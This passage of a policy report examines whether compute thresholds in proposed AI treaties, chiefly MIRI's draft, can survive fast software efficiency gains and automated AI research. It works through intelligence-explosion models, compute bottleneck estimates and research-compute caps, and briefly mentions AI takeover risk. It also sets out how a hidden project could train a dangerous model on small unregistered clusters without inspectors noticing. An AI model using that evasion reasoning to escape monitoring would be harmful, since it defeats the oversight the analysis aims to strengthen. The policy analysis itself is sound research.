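The most speculative quantity is how far software efficiency can improve before it reaches its limits. Forethought supposes that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 FLOP, and estimates that a human brain uses 10^24 to learn over a lifetime. Matching human learning would therefore reduce training compute by about four orders of magnitude, plus or minus two. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for learning more efficiently than the brain, through means such as better teaching material and learning rules that biology cannot use. MIRI's draft treaty would cap new training runs at 10^24 FLOP, the same amount Forethought assigns to a human lifetime of learning.

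Forethought ran the simulation many times with different values for these quantities. In about 60 per cent of runs, software alone produced at least three years' worth of AI progress at the recent pace within one year, and in about 20 per cent it produced at least ten years' worth. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years' worth would be a thousandfold gain in compute efficiency. Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers.

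### Limits on parallel research

A company with 900 times as much research labour would progress less than 900 times as fast, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and some steps depend on the results of others. Forethought assumes that 30 times as many researchers working in parallel are equivalent to about 8 times as much labour (30^0.6). It also assumes that labour and experiments each contribute half of software progress, which reduces the speed-up to 2.8 times (30^0.3).

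Faster thinking is more valuable than extra copies because it doesn't lead researchers to duplicate each other's work. In the same economic model, making every researcher think 30 times faster speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Combined with the extra copies, this makes progress about 15 times faster.

These losses also weaken the feedback loop. Forethought multiplies the exponent in the doubling-time formula by 0.3, so at r = 1.2 each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last, and at r = 0.7 about 9 per cent more. Progress still speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, but more gradually in both cases.

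The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up. If software progress starts out 8 times faster than today and r is only 0.7, Forethought's formula gives about 14 doublings of software in the first year, compared with 4 a year recently. That corresponds to a more than 100-fold gain in compute efficiency. Gains under an agreement could therefore be very large even if the loop started slowing down on its first day.

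### Other estimates of r

Measuring research effort as a single number assumes that enough quantity can make up for lower quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates the amount of AI labour that a chip can supply from the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Large gains on fixed hardware require both to improve fast enough. If AI can do only nine-tenths of the tasks, human work on the remaining tenth eventually limits the pace of research, however much AI labour is available.

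Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency by comparing how fast the compute needed to get a fixed result from AI falls, about 2.5-fold a year, with how fast staff at leading AI companies grows, about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. The estimated returns on capability are much higher, at 3.45, so efficiency is the likelier constraint. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with varying inputs, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

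Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates, including one by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for language models. The table combines some of these with Forethought's figures.

| Basis of the estimate | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, Epoch AI | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Image recognition, Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Image recognition adjusted for full automation, Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
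| Mainly the cost of running language models, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only the estimate for language models is entirely above 1, and it comes from years when compute was growing fast. Tadepalli's figure of 49 per cent has the same weakness, because the calculation leaves out experiment compute.

### Whether experiments would hold progress back

AI researchers usually have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works, and experiments need compute. Once AI systems had made the best possible use of a fixed set of chips, adding researchers would only leave more experiments waiting to run. Since each new improvement takes more experiments than the last, progress would then slow. Forethought considers this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion.

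Economists can express the objection with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. In the version that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses, with equal weight on both inputs:

pace of software progress = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is experiment compute, L is cognitive labour, and ρ describes how well one can replace the other. Both C and L are set to 1 today. If compute stays at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes the square root of C × L, which grows without limit as labour grows. The table shows the pace with compute held at 1.

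| ρ | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3.9× | 5.3× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 6.0× | 15× | 32× |
| 0 | 10× | 100× | No ceiling |

Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a substitution parameter (ρ) of about −0.4 for labour and capital. It argued that at this value, a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Increasing labour from 100 to 10,000 times today's level would raise the pace of progress only from 3.9 to 5.3 times today's.

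Forethought replies that manufacturing data are a poor guide to automated research because they cover situations in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. The data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero, possibly because firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Forethought also finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only sixfold, though it bases this on its own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not on measurements.

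A more specific reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. AI researchers could also run smaller experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Work on prompting, or on the tools around a model, often needs no large experiments.

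A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that training small models with less compute doesn't make more of these experiments possible. But Forethought notes that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for a decade, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen. Software progress did not slow down over that period, which is good evidence that researchers don't need a growing number of such experiments. It is weaker evidence that they can make progress on fixed hardware, because the experiments kept getting bigger.

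Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, the limit on compute has little effect at first but a large one later. With 100 times today's labour, progress is 6 to 10 times as fast as today, but with 10,000 times the labour it could be 15 to 100 times as fast. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

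#### Evidence from AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses estimates of staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. From these it estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far companies shift from labour to compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, compute eventually holds research back. σ is related to the substitution parameter ρ by σ = 1 / (1 − ρ).

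Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, at 2.58 when they treated raw compute as the input, which suggested that labor could easily replace compute. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

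The results differ because the price of computation fell relative to wages while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If the input is measured as raw compute, they bought more of it as it got cheaper, which suggests that compute can replace staff. If it is measured as frontier experiments, the share grew even though experiments were getting more expensive, which suggests that staff need experiments to make progress.

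Neither result is robust. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. If the number fell, as Forethought believes it did worldwide, the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong. Pricing compute another way lowers the higher estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just low enough for compute to be a bottleneck.

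Whitfill and colleagues, whose work on time horizons produced one of the estimates of software progress, treat experiment compute as the only input to that progress in their main model. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only explosion from the start. It also means that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. In an appendix they add human researchers, and halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50, but this version still has no AI workforce that grows as software improves. Their forecasts show how much a compute slowdown would matter if sceptics of a software-only explosion are right, but are not evidence for the sceptics' view.

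#### Training time and scale

Training a leading model can take months, which would delay each round of improvement. Forethought argues that developers could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve capability. Adding this trade-off to the simulation barely changed the results.

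The objection that innovation depends on scale is harder to dismiss, because extra AI researchers cannot supply the larger training runs that such innovation needs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer another explanation for the historical pattern: researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were working at ever larger scales. On fixed hardware, researchers would have a reason to look for different methods, though nobody has shown how many exist.

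### How much research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI help had raised their output about fourfold, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high.

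Claude has also become very good at improving software towards a fixed goal. Anthropic regularly gives it code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Gains this large may not be possible on code that engineers have already tuned. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, which can improve at most twofold.

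Anthropic's best example of autonomous research is a study of a safety problem, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, although humans had chosen the problem and the scoring. But the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, as sceptics expect when AI researchers have to rely on small experiments.

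Choosing what to work on remains mostly a human job. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone on an unproductive detour and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement, and used Claude as the judge, the improvement between models is more informative than the 64 per cent figure.

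OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not say how large the share had become.

None of these figures measures r, or how quickly the compute needed for a given capability is falling. They also come from companies that kept adding chips, so they cannot show how much the companies' AI systems would achieve on fixed hardware.

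Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold estimate for a rough test of whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, has added roughly 6.5 points. They take r to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs each roughly tripled every year. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold increase in productivity over those 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the 15 per cent needed.

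However, this conclusion depends on the assumed rate of software progress. The threefold rate is the older, pre-training estimate. At Anson Ho's tenfold rate, with research inputs still tripling, r is about 2.1 and the requirement falls to about 7 per cent a point, which Anthropic's reported gain would meet. But the fourfold estimate is probably too high, and it covers only the staff's own output, while research also depends on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is rising as models improve.

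Better data could settle much of this question. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the training compute of their models since 2024 and their spending on AI systems that do research. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, to test directly how far one can replace the other. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and propose using AI labour instead of human labour to cut the cost.

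## How efficiency gains undo a compute threshold

A compute threshold keeps a dangerous capability out of reach only while that capability takes more compute than the threshold allows. Software progress shrinks the requirement every year. If a capability takes C0 FLOP of training today and compute efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

required compute = C0 / g^t

The requirement falls to a given limit L after:

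t = ln(C0 / L) / ln(g)

A much stricter compute limit lasts only a little longer, because the added time grows with the logarithm of the reduction. Cutting the limit tenfold delays the date when developers can reach the restricted capability within it by 2.1 years if efficiency grows 3× a year, by one year at 10×, and by less than seven months at 60×.

### Two points of failure

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out two conditions for a training threshold to work. Models trained below the threshold must be harmless, and advanced models must need clusters large enough for inspectors to monitor. Continued software progress breaks both conditions.

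Once the compute needed to train a dangerous model drops below the legal threshold, a developer can train one on monitored chips without breaking any rule. Inspectors would count the run's FLOP correctly and find no violation. If the requirement drops further, a developer can train the model on a cluster too small to require registration, and inspectors never see the run. Governments can deal with the legal run by changing the law, but to deal with the unregistered cluster they have to locate more chips.

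### A worked case

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability would take to train, but suppose it takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. Suppose also that an agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP and leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, as MIRI's draft does. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Training efficiency would therefore have to improve 500-fold before a legal run could produce the capability, and 2,500-fold before an unregistered cluster could produce it in a year.

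| Growth in compute efficiency | A legal run is enough after | A year on 16 H100s is enough after | Earliest finished model on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 5.7 years | 7.1 years | 8.1 years |
| 10× a year | 2.7 years | 3.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 60× a year | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 10× a year, made eight times faster by automated research | 4 months | 5 months | 8 months |

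The bottom row uses Forethought's median estimate of the initial speed-up from full automation and assumes the speed-up lasts. Eight years of progress at 10× a year would then take one year.

The last column accounts for the length of the training run. A hidden project would finish sooner if it waited beyond the point when a one-year run was enough, because better methods would shorten the run by more than the extra wait. If efficiency improved 10× a year, the project would finish soonest by waiting 3.8 years and then training for five months.

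Sixteen H100s can perform a fifth of the banned amount of compute in a year, so a hidden run becomes possible soon after a legal run becomes dangerous. Governments would have about eight months between the two if efficiency improves 10× a year, and about one month with automated research. Training the same model on a single chip as fast as an H100 would require another 16-fold efficiency improvement, or 1.2 years at 10× a year. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible at about this point, when one consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

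### How far to trust the dates

The formula assumes that a method saves as much compute in a small run as in a large one. If future gains depend on scale as strongly as Gundlach and colleagues found for past ones, the dates in the 10× row would be roughly one to two years later, and the threshold would be stronger than the formula suggests.

The formula also assumes that efficiency can improve without limit, which errs in the same direction. Forethought estimates that if no software could learn more efficiently than the human brain, matching a human expert would always take about as much compute as the ban allows. Sixteen H100s would need five years to supply that much. But Forethought expects software to become far more efficient than the brain, so a physical limit probably would not keep the threshold effective.

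Other simplifications make the threshold look stronger than it is. Progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, or about two years of progress at 3× a year, and warn that a similar jump could come with little notice. The case also assumes that the project has only one small cluster and trains its model from scratch, but distributed training could let it combine several clusters, and it could start from a published model. If the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their peak speed, as the draft assumes, 16 H100s perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year. With progress at 10× a year, a year on the hidden cluster is then enough after 3.0 years instead of 3.4.

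The dates depend less on the starting compute estimate than on how fast efficiency grows. If the capability took ten times more or less compute than supposed, the dates in the 10× row would shift by one year. If efficiency grew 3× a year instead of 10×, the time until those dates would roughly double.

### Lowering the threshold

Governments could lower the threshold as training requires less compute. Inspectors already have access to monitored chips, so they would only have to refuse more runs there. MIRI's draft prepares for this by letting officials test any declared model trained within the limits, to learn how capable models of that size have become. The draft's thirty-day emergency procedure could then change the 16-chip cluster limit as well as the training thresholds. A conference to review the whole agreement would meet only every three years.

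Lowering the cluster limit is much harder than lowering the training threshold. Scher and colleagues point out that if training efficiency improves 3× a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors monitor has to shrink threefold every year to give the same assurance about what anyone could train. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and below two after two years. If efficiency improves 10× a year, the limit would fall below a single H100 within 15 months.

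Scher and colleagues mention that the limit could be lowered to eight H100-equivalents. They do not estimate how many more clusters this would cover, but they already expect clusters of 16 to be challenging to find. A limit below eight would cover every standard eight-chip server, and a limit below one would cover individual chips and eventually gaming cards. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider it morally undesirable. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice someone pooling large numbers of gaming cards, but that would help little once a few cards were enough.

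Lower thresholds also cover more harmless work. If officials cut the draft's reporting threshold from 10^22 FLOP to 10^20, one H100 would reach it in 28 hours, so a student who rented a chip for a weekend might need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft lets officials exempt safe applications such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the compute level at which training is banned. But officials would have to assess more exemptions as the threshold fell.

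Ordinary regulators face pressure to raise their compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore roughly double the number of models to oversee, and even an unchanged threshold covers more models every year. The forecast assumes that companies remain free to train larger models, so it indicates the burden on regulators under current laws, not under a treaty.

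#### Revising the rules fast enough

A body that revises its compute thresholds once a year has to set them low enough to stay safe until the next revision. If efficiency grew 3× a year, the body would have to divide today's safe limit by 3, and at 10× a year, by 10. If automated research produced eight years of progress at the 10× rate in a single year, the body would have to divide the limit by 100 million. That would lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP to 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about ten seconds.

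The draft's emergency procedure could change a threshold much faster. At the automated pace, efficiency would improve about 4.5-fold over the thirty days that an emergency cut lasts, so officials could keep up by issuing a new threshold every month. But they could not find hardware that quickly. The draft gives countries 120 days to locate and register their clusters when the agreement begins. If a lower cluster limit took as long to carry out, efficiency would improve about 400-fold in the meantime. Officials would also have to know about the progress, and tests on declared models would not reveal a method that its inventors had kept secret.

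Lowering the threshold late does not remove models that developers have already trained. Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model an unsolved problem, because models are easy to copy and a developer cannot prove that no copies remain. He concludes that governments would probably need some limits on AI research to restrain AI development for more than a few months.

Lowering the threshold matters less if governments care only about who has the most capable AI. Scher and Thiergart note that when everyone gets the same efficiency gains, whoever has the most compute tends to stay ahead, so monitoring the largest developers may be enough. Monitoring only those developers doesn't help an agreement that aims to prevent anyone from developing a particular capability.

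### Capability gained after training

MIRI's draft defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters. Giving a finished model better instructions, connecting it to a search tool or letting it reason for longer doesn't change its parameters, so these methods add nothing to the count of training compute, however much they improve the model's performance.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on selected examples, adjusts the parameters but takes very little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) says it usually takes about 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. Yet the paper cites estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A 20-fold gain equals 1.3 years of software progress at 10× a year, or 2.7 years at 3×. The paper's figures predate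 the first reasoning models.

Proposals differ on whether to count this later training. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act suggests adding up all the compute used to improve a model before its release, including compute for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning barely changes the total, that no established law links the combined figure to performance, and that developers would have to repeat the calculation for every modified version. Neither method solves the problem, because later training that adds 1 per cent to the total compute may improve the model's capability by far more than 1 per cent.

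MIRI's draft instead caps further training of older models at 10^23 FLOP, which is about what it would typically take to fine-tune a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The cap would therefore allow most ordinary fine-tuning of models up to that size. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

Longer reasoning is harder to regulate because the user decides how much compute to spend on it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a developer could train a model below the threshold and then use extra inference to make it as capable as models above it. This has limits, since a model at the level of GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. But the same paper reproduces results in which performance kept rising as inference compute increased 10,000-fold.

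A threshold that included inference would depend on how people use a model as well as how its developer trained it. The same model could be legal when it answers briefly and illegal when it works on a problem for a week. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that highly capable inference takes less compute as algorithms improve, so a threshold set for today's models would miss later ones.

Barnett argues that if a model becomes dangerous only after a great deal of reasoning, only large clusters could supply the compute, and the agreement would already monitor those. But more efficient inference would gradually weaken this protection as well.

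### Thresholds as a first filter

Researchers debated the value of compute thresholds well before anyone drafted a treaty around them. In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that she called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

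Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk, but each link is loose. They defend compute because regulators can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it without seeing a company's secrets. A developer using the same algorithms also can't reduce compute without producing a weaker model. They expected better algorithms to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk.

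They therefore recommend thresholds only as a first filter. Crossing one should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine most of the safety measures. European law already treats large online platforms similarly, requiring a service with 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks it creates.

Hooker's warning about fixed numbers looked justified later in 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Meta's largest Llama model without crossing the European threshold. Later work has mostly accepted the criticism but still supports using compute as a filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), which Heim co-wrote, recommends a mechanism for updating the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute may be the only workable measure until governments can evaluate models well. If a rule only requires companies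 to register, a badly placed threshold mostly means extra paperwork for some of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what matters and what regulators can measure.

This defence does not extend easily to a ban. Heim and Koessler advise pairing crude measures with light obligations, and setting the threshold higher as the obligations get stricter. MIRI's draft does the opposite, with an outright ban that starts well below the level at which the EU requires only notification and safety measures. Scher and colleagues accept that the ban would stop harmless models because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous one, and they consider a threshold that is too high far worse than one that is too low. The draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP is closer to what Heim and Koessler had in mind, because crossing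 it leads to scrutiny. Inspectors review the code and data before they approve a run, and officials may test the finished model.

But a filter works only on training runs that inspectors know about. Domestic regulators can usually identify the companies that train large models, and they can test a model later if its training run fell below the threshold. A government cheating on a treaty would not report its run, and once 16 unregistered H100s were enough for the run, it would not need a registered cluster either.

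## Limiting the compute spent on research

Governments could try to slow software progress instead of repeatedly lowering a compute threshold to keep up with it. Researchers test new methods on chips, so an agreement that limited compute for experiments as well as training runs might delay the improvements that undermine the threshold. Forecasters disagree about how far extra AI labour could make up for running fewer experiments, but published papers show how much compute past innovations took.

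### What past innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier models. They include the Transformer, ways of splitting text into units, lower-precision arithmetic, and methods for spreading a training run across many chips.

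For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute needed to train every model in the original paper. The estimate for the 2017 Transformer paper was 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the versions trained only to see what each part of the model contributed. The researchers trained all of these models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips.

Barnett also recorded how fast the hardware was, because some methods need many chips but little running time. ZeRO, for example, splits a model's memory needs across chips without changing the mathematical result. Its inventors did not need to train whole models to show that it worked, but they used hardware equal to about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations.

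Barnett then considered two kinds of limit. A FLOP cap would give each researcher or company a budget of operations for a set period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, which is about what one H100 can do in that time. A hardware cap would limit the chips each could own and use. About half of the innovations would have fitted under a FLOP cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and about half under a hardware cap of eight H100s. The table applies other FLOP caps to Barnett's estimates.

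| FLOP cap for each innovation | Innovations that fit | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 14 of 36 | Three days on one H100 |
| 10^21 | 18 of 36 | Roughly the training compute of GPT-2 |
| 10^22 | 24 of 36 | Reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty |
| 10^23 | 29 of 36 | A year on eight H100s |
| 10^24 | 36 of 36 | Ban in MIRI's draft treaty |

MIRI's training thresholds would therefore have stopped none of these experiments. The 24 innovations that needed the least compute took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in total. Sixteen H100s, which the draft leaves unregistered, could perform that many operations in about five weeks. All 36 innovations together took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, half as much as training DeepSeek-V3.

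The compute used in research was also a poor predictor of the resulting efficiency gain. The experiments behind the Chinchilla recipe used about 2,600 times as much compute as those behind the Transformer, but Gundlach and colleagues credit the Transformer with a 352-fold efficiency gain and Chinchilla with a 3.7-fold gain. A cap that blocked the most compute-intensive half of the research could have still allowed most of the efficiency gain.

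The result for hardware caps is less reliable because Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the innovations, including only 2 of the 12 that took the most compute. The eight-H100 cap might therefore have blocked more than half of the innovations. But most of those known to exceed the cap are methods for training across many chips, which a small hidden cluster hardly needs.

The compute used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that took negligible operations. The speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. Chips' performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so falling prices do not explain the increase. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks that caps at those levels might slow progress.

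The trend may partly reflect how much compute researchers had rather than how much they needed, since those with more hardware also used more operations. Barnett expects that researchers under a strict cap would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models. Those methods would be the most useful to a hidden project.

### What the catalogue leaves out

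Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in the final papers. Failed ideas and early trials also used compute, and nobody has published how much. Even a large undercount would change the result only moderately. If every innovation had really taken ten times as much compute, a cap of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed 14 innovations instead of 18, and a cap of 10^22 would have allowed 18 instead of 24.

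Confirming an idea at scale can take more compute than discovering it. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so developers test promising ideas again before using them in a full training run. The catalogue includes one such check, in which DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to validate fill-in-the-middle training, a method that teaches a model to complete a gap in a text. Developing the method took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Many other checks appear in later papers that Barnett did not count, or are never published.

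A cap would therefore slow the leading companies more than the catalogue suggests. It would slow a hidden project less, because a method only has to work at the scale where the project will use it. A group that can train with at most 10^23 FLOP does not need to confirm that its methods work at 10^26.

The calculation also treats each innovation separately. A real cap would cover all of a team's work over a month or a year, so the team would have to choose among ideas, and progress could slow even if the cap allowed enough compute for any one of them. This helps reconcile Barnett's results with the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which software progress depends entirely on experiment compute.

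The catalogue omits post-training innovations and any that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have kept secret. Post-training has usually taken much less compute than pre-training, so its innovations may also take less compute to develop, although companies now spend more on it than they used to. Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would need to combine them with other measures, such as laws.

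### Software overhang

An agreement could delay large training runs but leave research unrestricted. Researchers would then keep finding better methods without putting them to use. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy research group, calls this build-up of unused progress a software overhang in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026).

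Suppose governments block large runs for two years while compute efficiency grows 10× a year. The first run they allow will have 100 times the effective compute of the same run two years earlier, and the resulting model could be far more capable than any its overseers have tested. Lifland also warns that rivals could steal the unused methods, or the methods could spread in other ways. This may be worse for a compute threshold, because a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^24, and anyone with the methods could reach it without exceeding MIRI's limit.

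AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that the overhang from restricting training compute leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the restriction and progress can then catch up with where it would have been. Officials could avoid a sudden change by relaxing limits slowly, but they cannot control when an agreement collapses or a hidden project starts training.

This is why Lifland wants to slow research as well as training. Slower research leaves fewer unused methods to steal or apply all at once. But a research limit can still create a hardware overhang, because companies that move chips to other work can move them back. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues warn in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that this spare compute could make AI capabilities surge very quickly if an international agreement broke down.

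### Disclosing and reallocating compute

Two of Lifland's colleagues published a detailed scheme in mid-November 2026. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose how they use their compute and then shift much of it from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. Disclosure would take four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips. An entry for a research job names its owner and gives the chip type, running time, code and datasets. An entry for inference gives the model, the customer's account and the amount of text, plus a transcript unless the company has agreed not to keep one.
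2. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. They also convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimate how much compute sat idle.
3. The company publishes the share of compute that went to each use.
4. An independent auditor checks the published shares.

Capabilities work means anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. It includes experiments, data generation, training runs and the AI systems that help with any of these. A cap on compute for capabilities work is therefore broader than a cap on compute for experiments alone. It limits both the experiments and the number of AI systems doing research, so it should slow progress whether experiments or labour are the scarcer input.

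The fuller version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the proposal's website (Dean and Larsen, 2026), suggests that companies make a disclosure every two weeks. Each disclosure would explain the company's methods, estimate the error and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work. Companies would first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or other filings that carry real liability for false statements.

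Larsen and Dean illustrate the shift with example figures, which do not describe any particular company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities share includes a small amount of compute that served customers but also produced material for training. Larsen and Dean base their main estimate on a cap of 15 per cent and do not treat 20 per cent as the right level.

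#### The claimed delay of a year

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the delay to put a more durable agreement in place, such as MIRI's.

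The estimate depends on how fast AI would otherwise progress. Cutting capabilities work from 66 to 15 per cent of a company's compute is a 4.4-fold reduction. If progress slowed by the same factor, advances that would otherwise take about three and a half months would take fifteen and a half, a delay of a year. But if researchers lose as much to duplicated effort as Forethought assumes, and experiments suffer the same loss, progress would slow only about 2.4-fold. A year's delay would then require slowing advances that would otherwise take eight or nine months.

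In an earlier proposal from the same group, Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies spend at least 70 per cent of compute on customers and 25 per cent on safety research, which would leave 5 per cent for capabilities. They assumed that the limits would start once AI had fully automated software engineering, and that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute on them would. The delay from such a cap therefore depends on when it starts and how much progress comes from work outside the capabilities category.

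#### The claimed audit error of 6 per cent

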